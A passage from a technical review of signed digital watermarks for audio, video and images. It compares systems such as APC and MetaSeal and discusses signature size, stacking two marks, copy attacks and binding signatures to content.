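*Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (Yang and Liu, 2026) adapts the idea to video. Its 1,024-bit payload consists of a 32-byte message, a 64-byte Ed25519 signature, two bytes of formatting information and 30 bytes of Reed–Solomon redundancy. The software writes the payload into the phases of patterns in one of the video's two color channels. These patterns repeat every 8 to 20 pixels, which is coarse enough to survive ordinary compression.

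Converting a video from 30 to 24 frames per second changes its frame numbers, so a decoder that relies on them looks for the wrong bits. Yang and Liu instead divide the payload into four parts and repeat each part for 30 consecutive frames. Each part uses its own set of patterns, so the decoder can identify which part a frame belongs to from the picture alone. On three test clips, this layout survived the conversion, while a layout based on frame numbers gave readings no better than chance.

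The software also adjusts the mark's strength for each video. It starts with a faint mark, at a target PSNR of 42 decibels, then saves the video and runs the ordinary public verifier on it. If the signature fails, it tries again at 40 decibels, and so on down to 32. The signer can do this because the verifier contains no secrets.

Yang and Liu ran this procedure on 1,000 varied clips of 120 frames each:

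| Target PSNR | Clips signed successfully |
|---|---|
| 42 dB | 700 |
| 40 dB | 176 |
| 38 dB | 72 |
| 36 dB | 23 |
| 34 or 32 dB | 22 |
| None | 7 |

The total of 993 counts the clips the system could sign and does not measure how many signatures survive sharing. The procedure accepts a clip only if it has just verified, which partly explains a high rate on undisturbed files. The verifier rejected all 1,000 attempts with a wrong key.

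The evidence on survival is thinner, as it comes from only three test clips. Their signatures verified after fairly strong H.264 compression, shrinking to half size, conversion to 24 frames per second, added noise and a change in brightness. Under stronger compression, only one of the three verified. One of the two failures had 97.8% of its bits right. This fits the arithmetic above, since at that accuracy about 21 of the 128 bytes would be wrong if errors were independent, and the code can repair only 15.

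Signers can test for such damage in advance by accepting a mark only if it also survives a chosen kind of processing. Yang and Liu tried this on 265 clips that had failed at the faintest setting, using conversion to 24 frames per second as the test, and found a strong enough mark for 189 of them. All 189 then survived another round of H.264 compression, and 97.4% of them survived shrinking to half size, which is about 69% of the original 265.

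The picture quality is also uncertain. In a separate test of six clips at the 42-decibel setting, the measured PSNR was between 35.5 and 40.8 decibels. The paper doesn't explain this shortfall. Saving the video with lossy compression after embedding would lower the figure.

Cropping is the main weakness. Signatures failed on all three clips after a crop to 90% of the frame. Yang and Liu defend this as intentional, because accepting a cropped video would mean certifying a frame with part of its content missing. That rule is sensible for evidence in court, but it is a serious limitation for labelling synthetic media, because people often crop videos to fit a phone screen, and an AI-generated video is still AI-generated after cropping. Signatures in the alternative layout, which is based on frame numbers, verified on all three cropped clips, so choosing a layout meant choosing between tolerating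 crops and tolerating changes in frame rate.

A more basic problem is that the verifier needs more than the public key. It also needs the message length, the embedding mode and a nonce, which is a public value that determines where the bits are. The nonce differs for every video so that an attacker can't find a common pattern by averaging many videos from one signer. Yang and Liu suggest storing these items next to the file, for example in a manifest. But if a social network strips the metadata, it strips the nonce too, and the third person in the railway example would again need a registry to look it up. The audio version doesn't have this problem because the public key alone determines its layout.

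For comparison, Yang and Liu ran the same tests on Chunky Seal's 1,024-bit payload. On one clip, its readings were no better than chance as soon as they saved the video. On the other two, 94% and 95% of bits were correct. With an ideal error-correcting code, that would leave about 680 and 750 usable bits, in theory enough for a signature and a short message. The comparison doesn't rule out using learned watermarks to carry signatures in video, because Yang and Liu didn't add error correction to Chunky Seal, and its developers had designed it for still images.

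### Signatures carried by trained networks

Zhou and colleagues tried to train HiDDeN to carry 512 bits, but the extractor never did much better than guessing. Their own system, MetaSeal, hides a picture instead of a string of bits.

MetaSeal first uses an image-captioning model to write a sentence describing the photograph. The signer signs this sentence with ECDSA, another widely used scheme with 512-bit signatures, and the software puts the sentence and the signature into a QR code, a grid of 53 by 53 black and white squares called modules. In an image 512 pixels wide, each module is almost 10 pixels on each side, so the extractor can get many pixels wrong and still tell black from white. QR codes also include Reed–Solomon error correction. To verify the picture, the software extracts the QR code, scans it and checks the signature with the public key.

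A single network both hides and recovers the code. It is an invertible neural network, meaning that someone with its complete output can calculate its input. The network has 16 blocks, and each one updates the image data $I$ and the QR code data $V$ as follows:

$$I' = I + \phi(V), \qquad V' = V \odot e^{\alpha(\rho(I'))} + \eta(I').$$

$\phi$, $\rho$ and $\eta$ are small trained networks, $\alpha$ limits the scaling, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. To reverse the step, the software uses $I'$ to undo the second equation and recover $V$, then subtracts $\phi(V)$ from $I'$ to recover $I$.

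The extractor could recover the QR code exactly if it had both outputs, but it receives only the image output, which becomes the marked picture. The software discards the other output because there is nowhere to keep it, and the extractor uses random noise in its place. Recovery therefore depends on training the network to put everything the extractor needs into the image.

After training, MetaSeal recovered every QR code and verified every signature on undamaged images, both photographs and generated ones. Zhou and colleagues put its payload at 88 times HiDDeN's usual 32 bits, but they count all 2,809 modules of the QR code, including the corner markers and the error correction. A QR code of this size can hold at most 230 bytes of data, or about 58 times HiDDeN's payload, which is still plenty for a 64-byte signature and a sentence.

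The drawbacks are visibility and fragility. MetaSeal's PSNR was 34 to 35 decibels on 512-by-512-pixel images, while Pixel Seal's 256-bit mark reached 47 on a different set of pictures. A gap of 12 decibels means the average squared change to a pixel is about 16 times as large. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the QR code's high contrast contributes to visible artifacts. Larger pictures look better because the code takes up a smaller share of them. At 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, PSNR rose to between 39 and 41.

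MetaSeal signatures verified reliably after JPEG compression only at quality settings above 84. They tolerated enlargement but not much shrinking, and 83% verified after a 25% crop. The screenshot that Nemecek and colleagues simulated involved heavier compression and more shrinking, so a MetaSeal signature on the railway picture would probably not survive until the picture reached the third person. Training for compression did help, as a version trained without it failed even at JPEG quality 99.

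Zhou and colleagues say some of this fragility is deliberate, because a mark that survives more changes also authenticates more altered pictures. I don't find this very persuasive for JPEG compression, which usually doesn't change a picture's meaning. They also list limited robustness among the system's shortcomings.

Their comparison of QR codes with ordinary payload bits is also less decisive than it looks. The QR code's advantage comes from spreading each module over many pixels and adding error correction, and a conventional watermark can do both. HiDDeN, from 2018, was also a weak baseline, since the later Chunky Seal can carry 1,024 bits.

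Anyone can check a MetaSeal signature with the public key, but extracting the signature from a picture takes the trained network. Zhou and colleagues assume that attackers don't have the network's parameters because it runs on a cloud service. With that setup, people can't verify pictures offline. If the developers published the network instead, everyone would also have the embedder, because the same parameters embed and extract signatures. Nobody could use it to sign new statements, but copying old signatures into other pictures would become easier.

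*DeepSignature* (Graf, Willi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one network condenses a picture's content into a compact watermark, the signer signs it digitally, and another network hides the result in the pixels. The system signs a numerical description of the picture rather than a sentence about it, as MetaSeal does, and this also lets the verifier estimate where the picture has been edited. The watermark verification rate was 100% on three collections of edited images. Graf and colleagues report a trade-off among invisibility, robustness and the ability to detect changes, and they let users choose the balance. They intend the system to run on the user's own device and plan to publish its code and trained networks.

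The framework in *README* (2025) is designed to embed a longer signature of 2,048 bits. It increases the capacity of a learned watermark with a cropping-based method, and an additional module corrects wrong bits before the signature check.

The systems with detailed test results differ in what they demand of the verifier as well as in what they survive:

| | APC for audio | APC for video | MetaSeal |
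|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded data | 1,160 bits | 1,024 bits | QR code with up to 230 bytes |
| Typical quality | PESQ 3.82 | Mostly 38 to 42 dB target PSNR | PSNR 34 to 35 dB |
| Compression | MP3 and Opus from 96 kbps, AAC and OGG from 128 kbps | Moderate H.264 | JPEG above quality 84 |
| Cropping | Tolerates large cuts | Fails | Partly tolerates small crops |
| Needed besides the public key | Public software | Public software, nonce, mode and message length | The trained network |

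APC for audio comes closest to the original goal of checking a file using only a public key and freely available software. I know of no equally good result for still images, where the signature would have to survive a typical social network's compression.

### Signature size and post-quantum schemes

All of these systems depend on the signature being short. The signer can shorten the message, but not the signature:

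| Scheme | Signature size | Bits | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 512 | In current use |
| ECDSA with the P-256 curve | 64 bytes | 512 | In current use |
| RSA-1024 | 128 bytes | 1,024 | Too weak for new signatures |
| RSA-2048 | 256 bytes | 2,048 | In current use |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 19,360 | Designed to resist quantum computers |

An Ed25519 signature is half the size of an RSA-1024 signature and more secure. The US standards agency NIST no longer allows new RSA-1024 signatures, and C2PA excludes them. Even with Ed25519 and an empty message, APC needs 768 bits, including the length field and error correction. This is 48 times AudioSeal's payload.

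A large enough quantum computer could forge Ed25519, ECDSA and RSA signatures. ML-DSA, a newer US standard, is meant to prevent this, but even its smallest signatures are 38 times as long as Ed25519's. With the same message and the same proportion of error correction, signing a recording with APC and ML-DSA would take about 78 seconds of sound instead of 4. It would also be less reliable, because a Reed–Solomon code of this type can't cover more than 255 bytes. The software would have to split the data into at least 13 blocks, or 22 if it kept them close to APC's present size, and recover every one. At a bit accuracy of 0.99, it would recover each of the 22 blocks about 91% of the time, but all of them only about one time in seven. Fewer, larger blocks would be more reliable, though still less reliable than APC's single block is now.

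Pictures have even less room. An ML-DSA signature is 19 times as long as Chunky Seal's payload. The largest standard QR code could hold one, with about 500 bytes to spare, but its modules would be less than 3 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image. MetaSeal already became less robust when Zhou and colleagues increased its grid from 53 to 85 modules across. Petrov and colleagues calculated that a small image can carry at most about 26,000 bits through simplified JPEG compression, which is enough for an ML-DSA signature, but only 904 bits through a severe crop. No improvement in training could therefore make the signature survive that crop in an image that small.

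Falcon, a more compact post-quantum scheme, has signatures of about 666 bytes. That is still more than 5,000 bits before error correction, five times what Chunky Seal can carry. A registry avoids this limit because a 128-bit pointer can refer to a signature of any length. For now, an operator that needs post-quantum signatures for pictures and short recordings would have to keep the signatures in a manifest and embed only the pointer.

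## Two marks in the same signal

A signature written into the media fails under some common processing. MetaSeal's signatures don't survive strong JPEG compression, and APC's video signatures don't survive cropping. An operator could add a learned watermark to the same file as a more durable second mark, as long as neither mark damages the other. One audio test shows that this can work with almost no loss. The evidence for pictures is less direct. Researchers have stacked learned watermarks on each other, and one design combines a signature with a private mark that isn't learned, but none of these studies combines a learned watermark with a signature in the same picture.

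### How one mark can damage another

Both marks have to go where compression does little damage and people are unlikely to notice them, so they tend to overlap. AudioSeal, for instance, works on sound up to 8 kHz, and APC writes its signature between 1.3 and 7.3 kHz.

The mark embedded first is at greater risk. The second embedder processes the first mark as part of the picture or recording and adjusts for it, but the second mark is noise to the first mark's extractor. For example, APC's magnitude channel stores each bit in the difference in strength between two neighboring frequencies. If a learned watermark is already there, the software includes it when measuring the difference and can still set the exact value it needs. A learned watermark added afterwards changes that difference, and once the change exceeds half of APC's step size, that copy of the bit is wrong.

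Two marks also change the media more than one does. If their patterns are unrelated, the average squared changes add up, so two marks with PSNRs of $P_1$ and $P_2$ decibels together give

$$P_{12} = -10\log_{10}\!\left(10^{-P_1/10} + 10^{-P_2/10}\right).$$

Measurements in *Signpost Watermarking* (Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse, 2026) closely match the formula. On 1,000 images, Pixel Seal alone had a PSNR of 43.3 decibels and a variant of TrustMark alone had 47.4. The formula predicts 41.9 for both together, and the measured values were 41.9 and 41.8, depending on which mark was added first. When one mark is much stronger, adding the other lowers the PSNR very little. For example, adding Pixel Seal to a MetaSeal picture should lower it by only about 0.2 decibels.

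The good fit also suggests why an extractor can tell two marks apart. A 256-by-256-pixel color image contains 196,608 numbers, and two random patterns of that size typically have a correlation of only about 0.002. Learned patterns aren't random, since they all favor places such as edges, but separately trained networks can still learn patterns that have little in common.

### The AudioSeal stacking test

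Yang and colleagues embedded a 16-bit AudioSeal message in the first 300 clips of their speech benchmark, then signed the clips with APC. AudioSeal runs at 16,000 samples per second and the clips were at 44,100, so they converted the clips down to embed the message and back up before signing. To separate the effect of the watermark from that of the conversion, they also signed a control set that was converted the same way but not watermarked.

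AudioSeal's message survived intact in all 300 clips under each of the eight benchmark conditions, and also after MP3 compression at 64 kilobits per second and after a simulated loss of 3% of audio packets. Compared with the control, four fewer signatures verified after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, and four fewer after OGG compression. The number of signatures that verified didn't change in the other six conditions.

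Yang and colleagues conclude that the watermark causes no systematic loss of signatures. A drop of four clips in 300 is small enough to be chance. But MP3 and OGG were the only two conditions that seriously tested the signature, and both showed a loss, so a real loss of about one percentage point is possible, though it would hardly matter in practice.

AudioSeal's perfect score is more surprising, because APC makes the larger change to the sound. The part of the clip that APC leaves undisturbed is unlikely to explain the score. APC writes nothing after the first 7.8 seconds of a ten-second clip, which leaves AudioSeal's detector over two seconds of undisturbed sound. But when the cropping tests silenced the last 20% of a clip, only 0.2 seconds of that stretch remained, and the message was still correct every time.

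The test covers one pair of marks on clean English speech. The benchmark has 1,905 clips from 40 speakers, so the first 300 may come from only six or seven people. The team ran no listening test. If the changes from the two marks add up as they do in pictures, AudioSeal would lower the signal-to-noise ratio of a signed clip by about 1 decibel, from 21 to 20. The team also did not deliberately attack the stacked clips or resynthesize them with a neural codec, although surviving resynthesis is their main stated reason for adding a learned watermark.

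The detailed results also cover only one order, with the signature added last. An operator can choose that order, but a platform that later adds its own watermark to every upload reverses it. APC still verified 98.3% of clips after the researchers added brown noise that was stronger than AudioSeal's mark, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. However, brown noise is mostly low-pitched and largely misses the frequencies APC uses, so this is weak evidence that APC would survive a later watermark.

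### Pairs of learned image watermarks

*On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks* (Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on putting two watermarks in the same image. The team expected the second watermark to wipe out the first. They took eight methods, six of them learned, and applied every pair in both orders to 1,020 stock images. They counted a message as recovered only if every bit was correct, as a signature also requires.

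| First mark | Second mark | First message recovered: alone, then with second mark | Second message recovered: alone, then over first mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark B | SSL | 96%, 94% | 94%, 98% |
| SSL | TrustMark B | 94%, 82% | 96%, 95% |
| TrustMark B | RoSteALS | 96%, 39% | 72%, 66% |
| RoSteALS | TrustMark B | 72%, 49% | 96%, 96% |
| TrustMark B | TrustMark Q | 96%, 0% | 94%, 94% |
| TrustMark B | TrustMark B | 96%, 0% | 96%, 91% |

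Most pairs of different methods coexisted, and the mark embedded first took nearly all of the damage. For some pairs, the order mattered a great deal. With TrustMark B and SSL, embedding TrustMark first gave good results for both marks, while the opposite order lowered SSL's score by 12 percentage points. RoSteALS damaged most of the learned marks already present. No method could keep two of its own messages in the same signal, and the two TrustMark variants erased each other.

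Petrov and colleagues compare coexisting watermarks to radio stations that happen to choose different frequencies with no authority assigning them. They don't take the comparison literally, because neural watermarks don't divide neatly into frequencies. They also offer a geometric explanation, in which a robust watermark can use only marked images that remain distinguishable after editing. These are a sparse selection of all the images that look like the original. Many such selections are possible, so two methods trained separately will probably end up with different ones. This explanation is an intuition based on a toy example, and the team leaves a formal analysis for later work.

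Using two marks also reduced image quality for every pair. When the researchers weakened the marks until the PSNR matched the average of the two methods used separately, they recovered noticeably fewer messages for most pairs, though often still some. They also tried computing both patterns from the unmarked picture and adding the average of the two. This preserved quality better but tended to recover fewer messages. It would work badly for a signature like APC's. If APC needed to move a gap from 2.3 steps to 3.0, for example, half of that move would end at 2.65, barely past the boundary at 2.5.

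More recent watermarks coexist better. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, Pixel Seal kept at least 99.8% of its bits under every other mark, including a much stronger one. TrustMark's bit accuracy fell from 99.6% to 98.4% under Pixel Seal, a loss that its error correction can usually repair. But it fell to 72.3% under a watermark called ZOETROPE, which would leave about 28 of its 100 bits wrong. On video, no mark lost more than 2.5 percentage points when the video wasn't edited further. Most marks from different developers don't interfere badly with each other, but some do, so an operator has to test the particular pair.

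That study's main aim was to train a watermark that can coexist with others. The new mark is a 32-bit "signpost" that identifies which other watermark to look for, so software doesn't have to try every extractor. During training, the software added each of four existing watermarks on top of the signpost and penalized errors in reading the signpost. With TrustMark added on top, the signpost's bit accuracy after a range of edits was 96.0%, compared with 84.1% for a version trained without this penalty. Training against TrustMark alone made the signpost more robust to TrustMark but more vulnerable to another watermark, MaskWM.

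TrustMark also did better when the new signpost was the second mark, keeping 98.8% of its bits. The new signpost's faintness is a more likely reason than its training. Its PSNR is 52.4 decibels, against 45.8 for ZOETROPE, and the published training formula penalizes only errors in the signpost's own bits. The same training method could presumably prepare a learned watermark for a particular signature layer.

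Adding a second watermark can also weaken one built into the generator. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added an ordinary watermark to images that already had a built-in one. The built-in mark's average bit accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for one generator, but by seven to eight points for another, whichever watermark they added.

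Two marks can also be trained as a pair. Padhi, Tiwari and Ali (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Dual Watermarking for Image Copyright Protection and Authentication*, trained one system to embed a robust mark and then a fragile one, using different embedding techniques so that the second would be less likely to distort the first. The fragile mark contains a cryptographic hash of the picture with the robust mark already in it. To check it, the software estimates the fragile mark, subtracts it and hashes what is left. The robust mark has to be embedded first because adding it later would change the hash. The average PSNR was 46.9 decibels, and the reported accuracy was 97% for the robust mark and 95% for the fragile one. The system doesn't use a private key, so anyone with the embedder can calculate a hash and embed it.

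### Two rings of frequencies

Yang, who led the APC papers, tried deliberately assigning the two marks different frequencies in *Asymmetric Optical Image Watermarking* (2026). The design treats the brightness of a 1,024-pixel-wide picture as a sum of wave patterns. It puts a 1,024-bit payload with an Ed25519 signature in patterns that repeat 16 to 80 times across the picture, or about every 13 to 64 pixels, and a private mark in finer patterns that repeat 80 to 144 times. On a diagram of all the frequencies, the two ranges form separate rings.

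Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but detecting the private mark requires a secret key. Anyone who can detect the mark can also write it, so the design's security argument relies only on the signature. The private mark is a pattern generated with the secret key, not a learned watermark, and it carries no message. In the main version of the design, the pattern also depends on the signed data, so it differs from picture to picture.

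The design uses a lens to separate laser light into these wave patterns when it writes and reads the marks. All of the optics are simulated, with allowances for sensor noise and imperfect components. Yang has designed hardware but not built any. The signature also works in ordinary software without optics, and the table gives results for both versions on 877 photographs.

| Processing | Signature alone, ordinary software | Signature with private mark, simulated optics | Private mark, simulated optics |
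|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| WebP at quality 75 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 95.9% |
| Half size | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| JPEG at quality 75, then half size | 99.4% | 99.5% | 98.9% |

Across all eight conditions, 7,010 of 7,016 signature checks succeeded when images carried only the signature, and 7,006 succeeded when they also carried the private mark. The second figure includes the effects of the simulated optics, so the private mark can't have interfered much with the signature checks. There is no matching test of the private mark without the signature. The verifier found neither a valid signature nor a private mark in any of 40,670 unmarked images.

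Picture quality fell more. With the signature alone, 95% of pictures had a PSNR of at least 47.5 decibels. In the main simulation, that minimum was 37.1 decibels, mostly because the simulated lens opening was too narrow. A wider opening raised it to 44.4 decibels, about what the formula above predicts for two marks of similar strength.

The signature is far more robust to compression than MetaSeal's, and it would probably survive the simulated screenshot in the railway example, but it is much less robust to geometric edits. In separate software tests, it was readable in at most 0.6% of pictures after any of the crops tried, and in 7% after a three-degree rotation. Brightness scaling also damaged it. Pixel Seal, TrustMark and the other learned watermarks in the comparison kept at least 97.8% of their bits on average under the edits that broke the signature.

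The private mark can't fill this gap. In the main version, the detector needs the signed data to determine which pattern to look for, so if the signature is lost, the private mark can't be detected either. Another version uses the same pattern for every picture, but it may still be sensitive to changes in scale. A 1% scale error in the detector defeated the main version, and cropping a picture slightly and then enlarging it causes the same kind of mismatch.

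A learned watermark would work better with the signature, though the two would no longer occupy separate frequencies. Pixel Seal computes its pattern on a 256-pixel copy of the picture, which limits it largely to patterns that repeat up to 128 times across, and the whole signature ring falls within that range. Pixel Seal would probably still survive, since it kept 99.8% of its bits under MaskWM, which changes pixels much more than this signature does. It is harder to predict whether the signature would survive as well, but embedding it last should help.

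### The learned mark for survival, the signature for proof

Yang and colleagues recommend applying a learned watermark for resilience to resynthesis, then using APC for signing. The learned watermark can go first because it tolerates more wrong bits than the signature. The signature should go last so that nothing else in the operator's own software disturbs it.

Suppose the operator in the railway example embeds its code with Pixel Seal, then uses the software version of Yang's method to add the signed statement "AI-generated". The third person trims the app's buttons off the screenshot and cuts slightly into the picture. This makes the signature unreadable, but the Pixel Seal extractor's output still matches 240 of the 256 bits in the operator's code.

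The third person can reasonably treat the picture as probably AI-generated, which may be enough for a newsroom to keep it off the front page. They can't prove that the operator made it, because someone else with a copy of the embedder could have added the code. Yang and colleagues showed this problem with AudioSeal, using its public generator to create valid marks on all 30 clips they tried. APC accepted none of the clips they signed with a key other than the legitimate signer's. The missing signature isn't evidence of tampering in the railway case either, because almost any crop destroys it.

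A missing signature is more suspicious when processing rarely removes signatures from genuine recordings. Suppose every genuine recording from a broadcaster starts with both marks, and one in a thousand recordings with the broadcaster's watermark is a forgery that never had a signature. If the genuine recordings have only been through MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, about 0.3% of them will have lost their signatures. A quarter of the recordings with a watermark but no signature would then be forgeries. If rougher processing had removed the signature from a fifth of the genuine recordings, only about one in 200 recordings with a watermark but no signature would be a forgery.

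The signature can also outlast the learned watermark's message. None of the methods Petrov and colleagues tested could hold two messages written with that same method, so a second company that uses the first company's watermarking method may overwrite its code. This could become common now that several companies use SynthID, although the study didn't test it. A surviving signature would still prove that the first company signed the statement, and the new code would suggest that the second company's software processed the picture later.

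If the signature verifies but the extractor finds no learned watermark, the operator should be suspicious, because ordinary cropping and rotation tend to destroy the signature first. Someone may have removed the watermark deliberately, or copied the signed payload into a picture the operator never marked.

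## Tying the signature to the content

A signature hidden in a picture proves that the signer signed a particular statement, but not that the signer put the statement in that picture. If the operator in the railway example signs only the words "AI-generated", someone can copy the signed payload from the generated picture into a real photograph of a flood. The signature is still valid, so a viewer who checks it may wrongly dismiss the photograph as synthetic. Copying a news agency's signature into a fake picture would make the fake look like the agency's own work.

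### The copy attack

Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000), in *Watermark copy attack*, showed that an attacker can transplant a watermark without its key and without knowing how it works. A watermark looks much like faint noise, so the attacker runs the marked picture $x_w$ through a noise filter $F$ and treats whatever the filter removes as an estimate of the mark. The attacker then adapts the estimate to another picture $y$ and adds it. In its simplest form,

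$$\hat w = x_w - F(x_w), \qquad y_w = y + \beta \hat w,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. Kutter and colleagues tried the attack on commercial and non-commercial watermarks and found it very effective.

Yang compared learned watermarks on residual transferability, a score for how well a mark's pixel pattern carries over to other pictures. Chunky Seal scored 0.85 and TrustMark between 0.31 and 0.76, depending on the variant, while Pixel Seal and Video Seal scored at most 0.04. A low score rules out only this crude way of copying a mark. Yang's own signed mark scored 0.00, but Yang points out that anyone with a public decoder and embedder can read a payload from one picture and write it into another.

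Keeping the embedder private may not be enough either. *PP-Mark* (2026) cites an attack by Müller and colleagues that needs only one marked picture from a generator. The attacker adjusts an unrelated picture until a neural network's internal description of it resembles that of the marked one, which transfers the watermark to the unrelated picture.

A pointer copied into another picture still leads to the original's genuine manifest. A copied signature also passes its check, and because the check is done offline, there is no registry that might detect the same record in two different pictures.

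Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith (2003), in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks*, formally defined the attack. The attacker receives a marked object $O_1'$ and an unmarked object $O_2$, and has to produce an $O_2'$ in which the detector finds the same watermark under the same key. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as the keys get longer. As a remedy, they put signatures from a trusted party into the watermark. They consider only detectors that have the unmarked original, but the third person in the railway example has just a compressed screenshot.

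### Signing a description of the content

The signature has to cover something the verifier can compute from the received copy. Compression completely changes a hash of the pixels, so designers instead compute a feature $w$, a string of bits that records coarse properties of the picture or sound. Compression usually flips only a few of these bits, but even one flipped bit would change a hash of the feature.

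A secure sketch deals with the remaining differences. It is a piece of helper data that lets the verifier restore the original feature from a slightly different one. In the optional content-bound mode that Yang and colleagues built for APC, the signer picks a codeword $q$ from an error-correcting code and calculates the helper

$$h = w \oplus q,$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Leaving out some formatting data, the signature on a message $M$ is

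$$S = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk,\; M \,\|\, H(w) \,\|\, h\big),$$

where $H$ is SHA-256 and $\|$ joins strings together. The software embeds $M$, $S$, $H(w)$ and $h$ in the recording. A verifier then takes these steps:

1. Read the payload and check $S$ with the public key.
2. Compute the feature $w'$ of the received recording.
3. Calculate $w' \oplus h$. This equals $q$ with errors in exactly the places where the feature has changed, so the error-correcting code can repair it to a codeword $q'$.
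4. Restore the feature as $q' \oplus h$, and accept the content only if its hash equals the signed $H(w)$.

For example, suppose the code has only two five-bit codewords, 00000 and 11111, so it can repair up to two wrong bits. The original feature is $w = 10110$ and the signer picks $q = 11111$, which gives $h = 01001$.

| | Compressed copy | Different recording |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of the received file, $w'$ | 10010 | 01101 |
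| $w' \oplus h$ | 11011 | 00100 |
| Nearest codeword, $q'$ | 11111 | 00000 |
| Restored feature, $q' \oplus h$ | 10110 | 01001 |
| Hash matches the signed one | Yes | No |

Signing the hash of the codeword $q$ and leaving the helper unsigned, which Yang and colleagues call a natural first design, lets an attacker reuse the signature on another recording. An attacker who knows $w$ and $h$ can calculate $q$, then make a new helper for any other recording. For the different recording in the table, the new helper is $01101 \oplus 11111 = 10010$. The verifier calculates $01101 \oplus 10010 = 11111$, gets the codeword that the signer signed, and accepts. When Yang and colleagues tried this substitution on random features, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, but it failed in all 20 when the hash of the feature was signed instead. In the example, the restored feature would be 01101, whose hash differs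 from the signed hash of 10110.

Signing the helper without the feature's hash isn't enough either. In Yang's image design, the feature has 255 bits and the helper only 76, so $2^{179}$ features share each helper. If features were random, about one unrelated picture in 270,000 would be close enough to one of those features to pass. An attacker with a large photo collection could search for such a picture. If the hash is signed too, only one of those features is accepted.

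### Transplants between recordings

The audio feature describes the part of a recording between about 65 and 1,270 Hz. The software divides this range into 16 frequency bands and the clip into 32 stretches of time, then measures the energy in each band during each stretch. It expresses the logarithms of these energies as a sum of wave patterns, much as JPEG does with pixels. It then records whether each pattern's coefficient is positive or negative, leaving out the overall average, which gives 511 bits. APC writes its payload at higher frequencies, so signing barely changes the feature. Among 200 signed clips, the median change was 0 bits and the largest was 5, within the 12 bits that the sketch can repair.

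Yang and colleagues gave their attacker the signed clips, the public key and the software, but not the private key or the unmarked originals. The attacker tried to move payloads from 200 clips into recordings of other speakers. Five clips had no readable payload. Of the other 195, 188 had signatures that were still valid in the new recordings, and the default verifier would have accepted them. The content check rejected all 188. With no successes in 200 attempts, the true success rate is probably below 1.8%. MP3 compression after the payloads were moved made no difference.

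A cleverer attacker would transplant the signature onto a similar recording. For each signed clip, the team searched 5,607 clips of speech, music and other sounds for the one with the closest feature, excluding copies of the same recording. The closest matches were 192 to 218 bits away, and the verifier rejected all 195 transplants. The closest of 5,607 random 511-bit strings would typically be about 214 bits away, so the features of unrelated recordings are only slightly more alike than random strings. The team also transplanted signatures onto eight copies of the signed recordings, which the verifier correctly accepted.

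Both attackers used existing recordings without altering them. Altering the new recording to bring its feature closer to the signed one would have been a much harder test.

Content binding also makes the signature less reliable:

| Processing | Verified, default mode | Verified, content-bound mode |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 at 128 kbps | 99.7% | 96.1% |
| FLAC | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Resampling via 16 kHz | 99.8% | 97.8% |
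| Low-pass filter at 8 kHz | 99.8% | 97.5% |

FLAC is lossless, so changes in the feature can't explain much of the loss in that row. A more likely cause is the payload, which grows from 145 to 244 bytes while the error-correcting code can still repair only 15 of them. According to the format's capacity formula, this leaves a ten-second clip with room for one copy in the magnitude channel instead of two, and raises the length of the shortest clip that APC can sign from about 4.1 seconds to 6.7. Sound quality drops only slightly, by 0.037 PESQ points.

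Yang and colleagues report no content-bound rate for cropping or for OGG, the hardest codec in their main benchmark. Cropping would probably cause more trouble than compression, because it changes which sounds fall into each of the 32 time segments. An operator who wants short excerpts to pass verification may have to do without content binding.

### What the proof for images covers

Yang's image design applies the same idea to a picture's coarsest wave patterns. Each of the 255 feature bits records whether one pattern's strength is above or below the median. The 76-bit helper can repair up to ten flipped bits. To save space, the payload leaves out the feature's hash. The verifier restores the feature, hashes it, and checks whether the signature fits the result:

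$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk,\; H(m \,\|\, h \,\|\, H(w))\big),$$

where $m$ is the message, again leaving out a fixed label. Embedding can flip feature bits because the payload and the feature both use the picture's brightness. The software therefore signs, embeds and recomputes the feature from the marked picture, up to six times, until the signed feature and the recomputed one agree.

Yang states the design's security as a proposition about an attacker who doesn't have the private key. If the attacker produces a picture that verifies with a message $m$, helper $h$ and restored feature $\hat w$ that the signer never signed together, there are two possible explanations, because the signature covers all three parts. If the signer never signed the final hash, the attacker has forged an Ed25519 signature. If the signer signed that hash for another combination, the attacker has found two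 different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Cryptographers consider both infeasible.

The proposition establishes only that the picture's feature is within ten bits of a signed feature, not that the picture is the one the signer signed. Whether an attacker can make a different picture meet that condition depends on the feature, so cryptography alone can't rule it out.

Yang tested straightforward copying by reading the payloads from 876 of 877 signed pictures and embedding each in another picture. None of the copies verified, and another 1,000 copies between random pairs of pictures also failed.

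In a deliberate attack on the feature, all 100 forgeries verified. The attacker knew the algorithm, looked for a flat target picture and adjusted it until its feature matched the signed one. The changes were small enough to meet Yang's quality limits, which were a PSNR of at least 38 decibels and a low score on LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference. Flat pictures are probably easy targets because their patterns are all weak, so a small change can push a pattern past the median. An attacker could use this to put a genuine signature on a picture of fog or an empty wall.

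Yang then tried a stronger binding that also signs the energy in the feature, which distinguishes a flat picture from a detailed one. None of 100 forgeries stayed within the quality limits, and at least 98% of ordinary copies still verified. The forgery result depends on the PSNR limit, which Yang chose after seeing the data. Under the LPIPS limit alone, 87 of the 100 forgeries would have counted as successes. A visible change in overall brightness and color, with a PSNR of about 21 decibels, also defeated the stronger binding. Someone who had never seen the unaltered picture might not find such a change suspicious, since people often put filters on their photos.

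### The theorem and its missing ingredient

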